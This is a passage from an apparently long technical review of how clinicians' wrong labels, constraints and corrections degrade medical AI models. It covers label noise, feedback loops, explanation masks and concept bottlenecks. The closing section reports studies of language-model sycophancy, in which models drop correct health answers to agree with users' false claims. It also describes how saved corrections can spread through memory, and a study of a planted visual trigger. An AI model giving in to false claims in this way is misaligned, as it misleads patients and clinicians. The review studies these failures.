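The formula assumes an unlimited supply of look-alike cases. In a real dataset, every X-ray is slightly different and usually has one label, so a flexible network can reach a lower loss by memorising each image's label. For an X-ray wrongly labelled "normal", the loss is lowest when the network outputs 0% for that image, whatever the labels on similar images. According to the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, networks learn meaningful signals first and fit the noise later, so performance on the developer's own data can look deceptively good.

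A memorised mistake is most likely to affect other patients when the presentation is rare, because there are few similar cases with correct labels to offset it. Suppose the training set contains four X-rays of an oddly shaped nodule and one has the wrong label. Even a model that averages the four labels gives the correct label a probability of 75% instead of 100% for the next such nodule. With a hundred X-rays and one wrong label, the probability is 99%. Random errors also don't reliably cancel out in small groups. At a 20% error rate, the majority label is wrong about 10% of the time in a group of three, and almost never in a group of a hundred.

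Developers often give corrections extra weight, because a few hundred of them would otherwise have little influence among a hundred thousand older labels. If the wrong label on the odd nodule counts ten times, the model's output for the next nodule like it falls to 3/13, or 23%, and the model calls it normal. In the group of a hundred, the same weight lowers the output only to 91%.

Giving corrections extra weight can also raise the overall error rate of the training labels. In the earlier example of a model that is right 98% of the time and an expert who is right 95% of the time, 72% of the expert's corrections are wrong. If she labels every case and all labels count equally, 5% of the training labels are wrong. If the developer counts each correction ten times, wrong labels make up 30% of the total weight.

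### Experiments with random and systematic errors

Xu and colleagues compared systematic and random label errors at equal rates. They used BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to text, to label images for a task it had not been trained on. Its errors were systematic in that it mislabeled similar images in the same way. For comparison, the researchers took correct labels and flipped the same proportion at random. They then trained a second model on each set, along with 10 to 1,000 correct labels.

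The results below are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Images | Labels wrong | AUC after random errors | AUC after systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node tissue, cancer or not | 27.2% | 0.938–0.958 | 0.841–0.854 |
| Skin lesions, eight diagnoses | 20.5% | 0.782–0.813 | 0.592–0.738 |
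| Chest X-rays, 15 labels | 28.3% | 0.575–0.600 | 0.619–0.627 |

Systematic errors did far more harm than random ones on tissue and skin images, but random errors did more harm on chest X-rays because most of the findings are rare. If 2% of patients have a finding and 28.3% of labels flip at random, about 95% of the positive labels are false. A model could still learn from such labels with unlimited data, but this one had 5,000. BiomedCLIP, by contrast, had given each X-ray a single score for "abnormal", which is a crude but still informative label for any particular finding.

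That score failed badly on one label, "No Finding", where it was inversely related to the correct label. The model trained mostly on that score reached an AUC of 0.284, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the formula, $r_0+r_1$ was above 1, so the factor in front of $p$ became negative and reversed the ranking.

Bad labels can still help a model trained on very few correct ones. With ten correct tissue labels, the second model's AUC was 0.579, and adding 50,000 labels from BiomedCLIP raised it to 0.846. With 5,000 correct labels, the AUC was 0.970. Adding 1,000 of BiomedCLIP's labels lowered it to 0.954, 5,000 lowered it to 0.937, and 50,000 lowered it to 0.874. The extra labels stopped helping once the second model had about 100 correct ones, which was also when it began to outperform BiomedCLIP. When most of the labels came from BiomedCLIP, the AUC stayed between 0.841 and 0.865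 across six networks of 8 to 89 million parameters, so using a larger network made little difference.

Xu and colleagues explain this with a formula for the model's error $R$ after training on $n_g$ correct labels and $n_w$ weak ones:

$$R = \frac{\alpha}{(n_g+\lambda n_w)^{\beta}} + \frac{\delta}{(1+\gamma n_g)^{\rho}} + \varepsilon$$

The first term is the error from having too little data, and both kinds of label reduce it. The second is the labeller's systematic bias, which only correct labels reduce. The last, $\varepsilon$, is the error that even the best possible model would make. The other symbols are constants fitted to the task. When the labelling errors are purely random, $\delta$ is zero, so in theory adding noisy labels never hurts.

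These experiments support the distinction between random and systematic error, but they are weak evidence of how much harm clinicians' wrong labels do. BiomedCLIP's mistakes may not resemble a radiologist's, and a quarter of its labels were wrong, which is a high error rate for a yes-or-no question.

Models were more robust to wrong labels in Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues' *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026). The researchers took 500 heart ultrasound images with outlines of the left ventricle, its muscular wall and the left atrium, and introduced errors into some of the training outlines. They left part of a structure unmarked, shrank or enlarged its outline, or gave it another structure's label. In the random version, the errors could affect any structure. In the systematic version, the same error was repeated every time, such as always shrinking the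 outlines.

Random errors had surprisingly little effect on a standard network. Systematic errors, especially shifted borders and swapped labels, did more harm, but Islam and colleagues judge that the network still performed well at moderate levels, with errors in up to 50% of images. They add that annotation errors typically affect less than 10% of data.

The formula suggests why 50% might be the limit. The researchers chose the damaged images at random, so the network couldn't predict which outlines would be too small. For a point just inside the ventricle's edge, the miss rate $r_1$ was the share of damaged images. When that share was below 50%, most labels for the point were still right. An expert who draws poor outlines only for enlarged hearts would cause a much higher miss rate in those patients, even if she damaged few images overall.

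Two other studies found some tolerance of wrong labels. In digital pathology, *Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels* reports that models compensated for up to 10% wrong labels on a yes-or-no task, and up to 20% on tasks with several possible labels. *CanID*, a classifier that identifies childhood cancers from gene activity, was retrained with between 5% and 50% of its training labels shuffled. Its accuracy fell as the errors increased but remained comparable to the original classifier's. Shuffled labels are spread over many cancer types, so the right type can still be the most common label when half the labels are wrong, whereas errors in a yes-or-no label all go to the one opposite answer.

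Real labeling errors are harder to handle than random ones. *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency* (2026) examined hand-drawn outlines of blood vessels and found that the errors depended on a vessel's direction, size and brightness. All three are visible in the image, so a model can learn where annotators tend to go wrong. Robustness to randomly flipped labels is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand clinicians' mistakes.

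### When the model influences its next labels

In all of these experiments, the labels existed before training began, but in a hospital, a model's output can affect the labels for its next version. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays in Boston, about 10% of which ended in death. In their scenario, the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors believe it and replace treatment with palliative care, and the patient dies. The next version trains on the death as though the prediction had been right.

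The false-mark rate $r_0$ is 1 for these patients, so $q=1$ regardless of their true risk. After each update, the developer in the simulation resets the threshold to try to hold the false-alarm rate at 20%, but measures that rate partly on records the model has already changed.

In a simplified example, the first version of a model flags 20 of 100 patients who would survive with treatment, and the records show 20 deaths. After an update, the model's threshold also flags 20% of the other 80, or 16 more patients, which raises the true false-alarm rate from 20% to 36%. After another update, the rate is 49%.

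The simulation also included clean records from before the model's release. These slowed the process, but false alarms on an untouched test set kept rising. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed this increase, because the AUC stayed stable. It depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, and the errors mainly moved the cut-off.

The update method had a large effect on how fast false alarms increased. They rose fastest when each update used only the newest batch of records, and slowest when updates used all the data, including the original training set. Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for keeping up with changes at the hospital. The increase was also considerably slower when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgment instead of the model's. The researchers call their study a worst-case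 analysis because, in its main version, doctors always believe the model and every false alarm ends in a death.

In their later paper on error amplification, Adam and colleagues examined which design choices matter. In most experiments, they again let every false alarm become a label. They note that the same results hold in reverse when missed cases become labels, as when a radiologist sees no highlight on an X-ray and reports it as normal.

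When the first version had a 10% false-alarm rate, simple and complex models deteriorated about equally. At 20%, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, a simple model that combines weighted inputs in a single formula. The network was the better model, however, when labels were clean and plentiful. Standard techniques that discourage a network from fitting individual cases substantially reduced the damage.

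Keeping old data helped too. Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean records and adds 20,000 new ones, of which 18,000 should be negative. If the model causes 10% of those 18,000 to be labeled positive, 1,800 of the 30,000 labels are wrong, or 6%. If the developer discards the old records, 9% of the remaining labels are wrong. In the experiments, frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones when the developer kept all the data, but they did clearly more harm when old data was discarded.

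Human correction helped more than the number of wrong labels it removed would suggest. One simulated model began with a 20% false-alarm rate, but random correction kept half of its false alarms from becoming labels. It deteriorated less than a model with a 10% rate whose false alarms all became labels, although both started with about the same number of wrong labels. This is probably because random correction leaves a mix of right and wrong labels among similar patients, whereas the uncorrected model mislabels whole groups of similar patients.

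Where no one could correct the labels, the most effective remedy in both papers was to exclude every patient the model had flagged from the next training set. This also discards many correct labels.

Evidence from a working hospital suggests a smaller effect. Since 2020, St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto has used CHARTwatch, a model that warns when patients on medical wards are likely to deteriorate. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to simulate retraining. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time.

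When an alert prompts treatment and the patient doesn't deteriorate, the record makes a good alert look like a false one, even though nobody has made a labelling mistake. A model that learns from such records will underestimate the risk of similar patients. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the general problem: when a risk score already guides treatment, a replacement score fitted to the resulting data will be miscalibrated.

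Label errors can also persist when a system learns new diseases in stages while retraining on a stored sample of older images. *Dual-Stage Clean-Sample Selection for Incremental Noisy Label Learning* reports that such methods perform significantly worse on medical images when some labels are wrong.

### Correcting an error that the model has learned

Nothing in the training process itself need reveal an absorbed error. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, show this with a simple model of learning. Training normally changes the parameters $\theta$ until the slope of the true loss, $\nabla L(\theta)$, is zero. If the labels add a constant bias $b$ to every step, training stops instead where

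$$\nabla L(\theta)+b=0$$

It converges just as smoothly, but to the wrong place.

In one of their main experiments, none of which were medical, researchers continued to train a language model on maths problems, but multiplied the correct answer by 1.25 for every problem about percentages, ratios or fractions. The training loss fell from 0.237 to 0.007, which would normally be a sign of success, but accuracy on the problems with altered answers fell from 67% to 6%. Accuracy on the other problems fell only from 77% to 70%.

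In another experiment, with small photographs in ten categories, half of the labels on cars were changed. When they were changed at random, the model still recognised 92–94% of cars. A second method based each new label on the model's own predictions. If the model had recognised the car, the label became its second choice; otherwise, the label became the model's wrong answer. The wrong labels were therefore concentrated in the categories that the model already rated most likely. With this method, the model recognised between 23% and 50% of cars on average, with large differences between runs.

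Zhang and colleagues then tested what would undo an established error. In an artificial search task, a model had to learn which regions of a five-dimensional space gave the best results. After 332 observations, it ranked a broad, easily found region above a narrow one that was better. The researchers added accurate observations to 19 runs with this mistake. Adding up to ten observations from random places corrected none of the runs. Adding one from near the better region corrected 13, two corrected 16, and five corrected all 19.

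The researchers tested the same idea on the photographs. During training, every photograph of a car had a small, faint square in one corner, and the model learned to use it to identify cars. Adding the square to photographs of other things changed 33.5% of the model's answers, compared with 1.2% for a model that hadn't trained on the marked cars. The researchers then continued training with 50 new examples, half of them photographs of other things with the square and the right label. This reduced the 33.5% to about 10%. The same photographs without the square reduced it by only 8.7 percentage points, to about 25%, and using 200 examples did not improve on that.

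Enough accurate observations would eventually reach a narrow region, so the search result doesn't prove that more data in general is useless. Ten random points are unlikely to land in one and add only 3% to the model's history. The researchers also knew in advance what the mistake was, which a hospital usually doesn't know.

The equivalent remedy for a model that has learned to mistake small nodules for vessels would be a set of confirmed nodules that look like vessels. Thousands of ordinary chest X-rays would contain few such cases, and if the same radiologists labelled the X-rays, they would probably repeat their mistake on those few.

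## How a wrong constraint changes the model

A label describes one case, but a constraint, such as a region to ignore or a finding that must never lower the score, can apply to many, so a wrong constraint can distort the output for patients whose own labels are all correct. The error can be hard to notice because it may barely change the model's average accuracy or even improve it.

### Why a constraint reaches further than a label

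Take a model with a single input $x$, such as the density of a spot, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model's score is $wx$, and training on correct labels gives the weight $\beta$. Now suppose an expert declares the density irrelevant on a share $\pi$ of the training images, and the developer adds a penalty $\lambda w^2$ for each of them. Apart from a constant, the average loss is

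$$(w-\beta)^2+\pi\lambda w^2$$

which is lowest at

$$w=\frac{\beta}{1+\pi\lambda}$$

If the expert marks 10% of the images and $\lambda$ is 10, the weight $w$ falls by half. Every later patient's score depends on $w$, even if the patient's images resemble none of the marked ones. Reversing the labels on a random 10% of the images would reduce the weight by only 20%.

The effect depends as much on $\lambda$ as on the expert's mistake. With $\lambda=1$, the same marks would reduce the weight by only 9%. But developers have a reason to choose a large value, since with a small one, a few marked images would have little effect among thousands of unmarked ones. If the rule covers every image, $\pi$ stays at 1 however many images the developer adds, so more data doesn't weaken the rule's effect.

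Unlike this model, a larger network can ignore the density on images like the marked ones and still use it on others, if it can distinguish the two groups.

### Teaching a model where not to look

Experts often supply constraints by correcting a model's explanations. In explanatory interactive learning, the model shows the expert its answer and an explanation, usually a map of the parts of the image that influenced the answer. The expert can correct either, and the developer then retrains the model. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six such methods.

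The methods exist because a model can give the right answer for a bad reason. Some photographs in a well-known collection of skin lesions have a coloured patch next to the lesion, for example, and a model can learn to rely on the patch. Correcting labels doesn't help when the labels and the answers already agree. Most of the methods therefore add a second term to the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{pred}}\big(f_\theta(X),y\big)+\lambda\,L_{\text{exp}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X),\text{expl}_X\big)$$

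The prediction error $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual loss on the labels. The explanation error $L_{\text{exp}}$ measures how far the model's explanations are from those the expert specified.

In the method called Right for the Right Reasons, the expert's input is a mask $M$, which is 1 for every pixel the model should ignore and 0 for the others. The explanation is the gradient, meaning how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. The explanation error is

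$$L_{\text{exp}}=\sum_n\big(M_n\,\text{expl}_\theta(X_n)\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero when slight changes to the masked pixels don't affect the output. The paper that introduced the method recommends choosing $\lambda$ so that the penalty and the label loss are similar in size, so the masks can influence training about as much as the labels do.

The formula works the same way whether or not the masked pixels are irrelevant. For example, to enforce the rule that nothing outside the lungs should affect a nodule score, someone may outline the lungs on a chest X-ray by tracing only the two large dark areas. A mask based on those outlines would also cover the parts of the lung that lie behind the heart and below the top of the diaphragm.

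Suppose 5% of X-rays show a nodule, never more than one, and a tenth of the nodules lie in the hidden part of the lung. If the model ignores that part, it can't distinguish these X-rays, which are 0.5% of the total, from the 95% that show no nodule. The loss is lowest when the model gives both groups the same probability, 0.5/95.5, or about 0.5%. A patient with an obvious nodule behind the heart gets a score of 0.5% even if every training label was correct, so checking the labels wouldn't reveal the problem.

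A fairly weak penalty can make a model ignore the masked region of an X-ray. Ignoring it raises the average prediction loss by only about 0.03, even for a model that could otherwise classify every X-ray perfectly. Training favours ignoring the region whenever using it would add a penalty larger than this increase. Correct labels counteract the mask less when the disease in the masked region is rarer.

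The same mistake causes different errors in other methods. Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT) rewards the model for relying on the pixels the expert marks, so a wrong mask pushes it to rely on a region without evidence. The counterexample method adds a copy of the image to the training data with the marked pixels changed, for instance to random values, and normally keeps the label. If those pixels contained the nodule, the copy is labelled "nodule" but shows none, and this wrong label has the effects described in the previous section.

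### Tests with faulty masks

Friedrich and colleagues tested the effect of wrong masks. They used small images of handwritten digits and of clothing, with ten categories each, and added a grey square to a corner of every training image. The shade of the square depended on the category, so a model could identify the category from the shade alone. The shade was random in the test images. An ordinary network trained with the squares classified 78.9% of the digits and 58.3% of the clothing correctly, compared with 98.8% and 89.1% for networks trained without them.

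The researchers then trained networks with correct masks, which marked the squares or, for HINT, the object. For comparison, they trained others with arbitrary masks. Each arbitrary mask was a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, placed to avoid both the object and the square. Such a mask neither adds nor hides useful information, so ideally it would change nothing. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the ordinary network.

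| Method | Correct masks, digits | Correct masks, clothing | Arbitrary masks, digits | Arbitrary masks, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right for the Right Reasons (penalises gradients) | +19.9 | +31.1 | +3.3 | +1.4 |
| The same with Grad-CAM (penalises a coarser map) | +18.5 | +20.3 | −4.2 | +7.9 |
| Right for Better Reasons (penalises influence functions) | +20.2 | +29.3 | −22.1 | −37.3 |
| CDEP (penalises the region's calculated contribution) | +18.2 | +18.4 | +17.8 | +12.2 |
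| HINT (rewards the marked region) | +17.7 | −0.1 | +4.1 | −3.2 |
| Counterexamples (adds edited copies) | +20.0 | +29.4 | +0.3 | −1.2 |

Accuracy changed by less than 8 points for four of the six methods when the masks were arbitrary. Right for Better Reasons lost 22 and 37 points, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to training collapsing into random guessing. Its average accuracy was about 57% on digits and 21% on clothing, well above the 10% expected from guessing, so perhaps only some of the five runs collapsed.

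On digits, CDEP improved almost as much with meaningless masks as with correct ones. This is worrying because a developer who saw the improvement would naturally credit the expert, whose input had made almost no difference.

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the methods are generally robust to feedback of varying quality, but their benchmark is weaker evidence of this for medicine. It tested useless instructions, such as masking a meaningless strip at the edge of an image, but not plausible wrong ones, such as masking part of the digit. A radiologist is unlikely to mask a meaningless strip. She will mask something that the model is using, which may be the disease if she is wrong.

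Some of its other results suggest that a plausible but wrong mask could have a large effect. Right for the Right Reasons needed masks on only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images to overcome the squares. When the masks covered only the top half of each square, it still gained 19.6 points on digits, nearly as much as with complete masks. Four of the six methods also repaired networks that had already trained on the squares for 50 rounds. This helps when the expert is right, but if a few incomplete masks can suppress a shortcut in a trained model, a few wrong ones may also be able to suppress a real sign of disease.

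A mask doesn't always remove a region's influence completely. After training with Right for the Right Reasons on digits, the gradient map showed no activity in the squares. But LIME, an explanation method that hides whole patches of an image and records the effect, still marked 32% of the squares' area as influential, down from 60%. The gradient map was the least able to reveal this remaining influence because the training had optimised that map. A wrong mask might therefore do less damage than the gradient map suggests, but a developer would need a different kind of explanation to find out.

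Test accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a mask has worked. On the skin lesion photographs, the Grad-CAM method reduced the share of the coloured patches marked as influential on its map from 35% to 1%, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. In at least one photograph, a model trained to ignore the patches relied on the dark corners of the image instead. Penalising a model for using one feature doesn't ensure that it will use a medically relevant one, so if an expert masks real disease, the model may rely on whatever else correlates with the label.

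### Correcting one finding or all of them

A concept bottleneck model predicts named findings and derives the diagnosis from them, so experts can work with the findings directly instead of masking pixels. They can overwrite a finding for a single patient, or constrain how it affects every patient's diagnosis. These two interventions interact, because overwriting a finding can change the diagnosis only as much as the model's rule for deriving it allows.

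*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) studies both in an artificial task where the correct findings and the correct rule are known. The model sorts cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, using seven findings such as a round head, pointed feet or knees. The images are so coarse that the model detects knees no better than chance. Corrections come from either a simulated expert who is right 80% of the time on every finding or a language model that sees a sharper image. In both cases, the software requests corrections only for robots where a correction has a good chance of changing the answer.

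| Source of the corrections | None | Up to one finding | Up to three | All findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Expert, 80% right on each finding | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Language model, about 80% right overall | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The expert helped most when she corrected a single finding. The software picked the finding most likely to change the final answer, which was often knees, and her 80% accuracy is much better than a coin flip. When she went through all seven findings, she also replaced answers that the model had got right. If the model detects a round head correctly 95% of the time, replacing its answer with hers lowers that to 80%. She gets all seven findings right for only 21% of robots ($0.8^7$) and makes 1.4 mistakes per robot on average.

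The language model was about as accurate as the expert overall, but it too was right about knees only half the time. To check whether this caused its poor results, Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two sets of answers about knees. Single corrections from the language model then brought accuracy to 88.5%, while those from the expert brought it to 84.0%. Swapping the answers on any other finding changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

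So a corrector's average accuracy can be a poor guide to the value of the corrections. A radiologist who is excellent on findings the model already recognises, but weak on the one it can't detect, would add little. The language model did no better in a version of the task where 87.5% of the robots were Glorps. Correct values for every finding raised accuracy from 83.9% to 97.3%, and the expert's corrections raised it to 90.6%. The language model's corrections raised it to 87.5%, the same accuracy as calling every robot a Glorp.

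The model's design also matters. In two of the three more elaborate designs that Skirzyński and colleagues tested, the expert's corrections lowered accuracy whether she corrected one finding, three or all of them.

As with any overwritten finding, a mistake here would become an absorbed error only if a developer trained the model on it.

### A plausible rule with the wrong sign

As a precaution, a clinician might ask that an abnormal finding never lower a cancer score. But calcium in a lung nodule often suggests that the nodule is benign, so the correct weight for calcium can be negative. Training under the clinician's rule would then set that weight to zero, the closest value allowed.

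Skirzyński and colleagues tested an error like this by forbidding a negative weight for knees, although the correct weight is negative. They consider this mistake plausible because both types of robot can have knees and the model can't recognise them. Accuracy on the training data fell from 93.0% to 91.5%, a drop small enough to pass an ordinary accuracy check. Before any corrections, the constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one on the test robots. But correcting every finding improved the constrained model by only 1 to 2 points and the unconstrained model by about 8, so the unconstrained model ended up more accurate.

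The scoring rule behind the task explains all of these numbers. Let $n$ be how many of five easily visible features a robot has, and let the other terms be 1 if the part is present and 0 if not:

$$s=6n+8\,(\text{pointed feet})-3\,(\text{knees})-2\,(\text{elbows})-16.5$$

A robot with a positive score is usually a Glorp. Elbows are not on the model's list of findings, so it can't use them. Knees change its answer only for robots with flat feet and three of the visible features, or pointed feet and two. If every combination of parts is equally common, these robots make up 31% of the total. The model classifies nearly all the others correctly whether or not it uses knees. The table compares the accuracy implied by the rule, if the other findings are correct, with the accuracy the researchers measured.

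| What the model uses for knees | Right where knees change the answer | Right overall | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct value | 78% | 93% | 93.0% (training data) |
| Nothing, because of the constraint | 72% | 91% | 91.5% (training data) |
| An expert who is right 80% of the time | 67% | 90% | 88.6% (test data) |
| A coin flip | 50% | 84% | 84.5% (test data) |

The constraint helped at first because it stopped the model from acting on near-random predictions. Later corrections added little, partly because the constraint had already prevented most of the errors they would have fixed. Final accuracy with the wrong constraint was less than two points below that of a model that always received the correct value.

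By the same calculation, using an expert's answer about knees beats ignoring knees only if she is right more than about 90% of the time. The simulated expert is right 80% of the time, so the wrong constraint would probably have been the better choice. Skirzyński and colleagues are right that the constraint removes most of the benefit of corrections, but whether that matters depends on how accurate the corrections are.

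The constraint does harm when better evidence arrives. Suppose a CT scan confirms that a nodule contains calcium, and the radiologist corrects the model's calcium value to match. Because the constraint set the weight on calcium to zero, this correction doesn't change the cancer score. The accuracy figures from before the CT scan didn't reveal the problem.

### When the list of findings is wrong

A strict concept bottleneck model can use only the findings on its list, so the list is itself a constraint. To imitate an incomplete list, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced "pointed feet" with the six foot shapes that appeared in the training images. The test robots had ten shapes, so 40% of them had a foot shape that wasn't on the list.

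Even with every listed finding corrected, the model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. With the original list, the figures were 91% and 93%. The list of specific shapes gave an expert no way to record what she could plainly see. An ordinary network that used the whole image and no list was right 88% of the time, about two points better than the corrected model.

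A finding can also have the wrong content even if its name is correct. Many developers save effort by having another AI model label the findings in the training images. Skirzyński and colleagues compared these automatic labels with clinicians' labels on a set of skin lesion images, using seven findings that clinicians had labelled. A model trained on the clinicians' labels improved from 69.0% to 83.8% when the researchers corrected all its findings. A model trained on automatic labels fell from 69.7% to 60.0% when they corrected up to two findings, and was still slightly below its starting point after they corrected all of them.

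The corrections were the clinicians' own values. The researchers traced the same problem in the robot task to leakage, meaning that a predicted finding carries information beyond whether the finding is present. For example, a model might output 0.62 for "streaks", and the exact number might partly reflect the lesion's colour. Overwriting it with 1 removes that information. When the researchers instead rounded the model's own predictions to 0 or 1, accuracy fell by a similar amount. A fall in accuracy after a correction therefore doesn't prove that the expert was wrong.

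### Evidence of tolerance

Constraints can also protect a model from wrong training labels. Skirzyński and colleagues trained models to check completed Sudoku grids and reversed up to 30% of the training labels. At 30%, an ordinary network lost about twenty points of accuracy, and a concept bottleneck model that had to learn the rule lost about five. A model with the correct rule built in lost none, because labels could not change the rule, which also means that correct labels could not fix a wrong one.

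Partly wrong knowledge can still be better than none. Dai, Pedrycz and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks*, trained models to predict how a pollutant spreads and how fast a piston cycles. The models had accurate measurements from only a small part of the range they had to cover. For the rest, they had "landmarks", loose statements that inputs around one value go with outputs around another. The training loss combined the two:

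$$L=\lambda L_{\text{data}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{knowledge}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the data, so a smaller value gives more influence to the landmarks.

The researchers then damaged the landmarks by shifting their outputs, shifting their inputs, or deleting some at random. In 35 of 36 conditions, the model still did better than one trained on the measurements alone. Deleting half the landmarks increased the error by 14% on average compared with intact landmarks, and the largest output shifts increased it by 19%.

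That record is good, but the competitor was weak. On the pollutant task, models trained only on the local measurements did worse than predicting the average every time. The model with intact landmarks also did worse than this baseline in one of the two pollutant settings used for the damage test. Even poor expert input can help a model that has almost no information about most of its range.

The errors were also random and independent, which is the least harmful kind. Dai and colleagues show that where several landmarks overlap, the output that best satisfies them is a weighted average of their central values. If four equally weighted landmarks have independent errors of typical size $\delta$, the error in their average is typically $\delta/\sqrt{4} = \delta/2$. If all four are off by $\delta$ in the same direction, the average is also off by $\delta$. Rules from clinicians who learned the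 same outdated guideline would be closer to this second case, which the experiment did not include.

Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, constrain a model's average response to an input instead. To find how a cancer score depends on nodule size, for example, one could set the size to 10 millimetres in every patient's record, leave everything else unchanged, and average the model's scores. Repeating this for other sizes gives a curve, the partial dependence:

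$$PD(x_k)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f\big(x_k,\,x_{-k}^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the chosen size and $x_{-k}^{(i)}$ is the rest of patient $i$'s record. The expert supplies the general shape of the curve, and the loss penalises departures from it.

None of their tasks were medical. They included predicting the strength of concrete, which they assumed to rise with the logarithm of its age. The constraint helped most when training data was scarce, and with 100 samples the advantage over an unconstrained model had disappeared. The method still worked with a wrong curve as long as the curve was a reasonable approximation. Even a vague curve greatly reduced the loss of accuracy outside the range of the training data.

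The form of the constraint probably explains part of this tolerance. In one version, the expert fixes only the curve's shape (logarithmic, for example), and training fits its height and steepness to the data. An expert who is right that risk rises with size but wrong about how fast would do little damage. The constraint also applies only to the average, so the model's predictions can still vary between individual patients.

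Claes and colleagues acknowledge that opposite effects can cancel in an average curve. If a treatment raises the risk for half the patients and lowers it equally for the other half, the curve is flat. A model could match a correct average curve while being badly wrong about both groups, so matching the expert's curve is weak evidence that the model is right about any one patient.

### When a wrong constraint does harm

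In these experiments, the damage done by wrong knowledge depended on what the model would have used instead. A rough curve is better than a guess about regions with no data, and a zero weight is better than a coin flip about knees. But a mask over the lung behind the heart removes a usable signal, and the model has no other way to detect the nodule.

The training data must also include cases that could show the rule is wrong. Claes and colleagues got their best results outside the training range by enforcing the curve at evenly spaced values, including values where they had no examples. At those values, no data would counter a wrong curve. The medical equivalent would be a rule about children in a model trained on adults. The rule may be the best information available, but the training data can't show that it is wrong.

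Where data exists, it can outweigh a wrong constraint applied as a soft penalty, but not one applied as a hard restriction. This protection is weakest for rare findings, as in the chest X-ray example, because breaking the rule lowers the total loss only slightly.

Ordinary validation, which keeps the $\lambda$ that works best on held-out cases, doesn't solve the problem, because Dai and colleagues found that it can reject good knowledge. On the piston task, validation on the local measurements alone led to a model that ignored the landmarks entirely and had an error of 0.194 across the full range. A selection method that also checked agreement with the landmarks gave an error of 0.090. Because this method assumes the landmarks are correct, it would be less useful for discovering that they were wrong.

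A harmful rule can also raise a model's accuracy in validation. Suppose a developer tests the lung mask on 2,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a nodule. Ten of those nodules are behind the heart or below the top of the diaphragm. The mask removes 20 false alarms caused by objects outside the lungs, but the model now misses those 10 nodules, all of which it detected before. It makes 10 fewer errors in total, so its accuracy rises by half a percentage point. A developer who selects the most accurate version will keep the mask.

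## How language models respond to wrong clinical corrections

A clinician's wrong reply to a language model can do harm without any retraining. How far the harm spreads depends on whether the software discards the reply with the conversation, saves it for later cases or passes it to a developer as training data.

### How long a correction lasts

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, using probabilities that depend on all the text so far. Suppose a model describes a spot on an X-ray as a possible nodule, and a radiologist mistakenly replies that it is a vessel. The probability of the model's next answer is then

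$$P_\theta(\text{answer}\mid\text{case},\ \text{first answer},\ \text{correction})$$

The radiologist's remark changes the text after the bar but leaves the parameters $\theta$ as they were. The model's earlier training determines how far the remark outweighs the rest of that text. If the software discards the conversation, the remark has no further effect.

If the software saves the remark, three more steps follow, and *MemGuard* (2026) describes how errors can enter at each. The software first writes a note, which may be broader than the remark, such as "small round spots in this region are vessels". When a later case looks related, the software retrieves the note and adds it to the model's input. The model then combines the note with the new case. One patient's correction now affects another patient's answer, even though the model's parameters still haven't changed. An instruction file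 needs no retrieval step because the software adds it to every conversation.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which changes the model's parameters $\theta$. If an example pairs the radiologist's message with the reply "You're right, it's a vessel", training raises the probability of that reply and of similar replies to similar messages. Because the change is in $\theta$, there is no separate note of the correction that someone could find and delete.

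### When a user contradicts a correct answer

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to give up a correct answer in favour of what the user asserts. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, measured it with 500 health questions that had verified answers. They generated a plausible false claim for each question, and a physician checked it. They varied the user's stated role, the evidence for the claim, whether the claim came before or after the model's first answer, and whether the model's instructions contained the verified answer. Five models answered each question ten times in each of the 48 resulting combinations, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

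The models switched to the false claim in 6.99% of trials when it came after a correct answer, and endorsed it in 2.53% when it came with the original question. The higher figure is the relevant one here because clinicians usually correct an answer after seeing it. However, Ping and colleagues note that an earlier study, SycEval, found more sycophancy when the claim came first.

Giving the models the verified answer only slightly reduced how often they gave in after a challenge, from 7.80% to 6.30%. The subject of the question mattered more. Across all conditions, the models gave in on 16.6% of questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk, but on only 1.8% to 5.5% of questions in the other categories.

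Invented evidence made a challenge less persuasive. The models gave in to 8.69% of challenges that cited no evidence, 6.63% of those citing an invented article and 5.67% of those citing invented guidelines. Four of the five models followed this pattern, but Qwen2.5-72B gave in more often when the user cited one invented article. Ping and colleagues suggest that models are better able to examine evidence when it arrives after their first answer. But an invented citation is itself a warning sign, which is missing when a clinician misreads a real guideline.

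### Claims from patients

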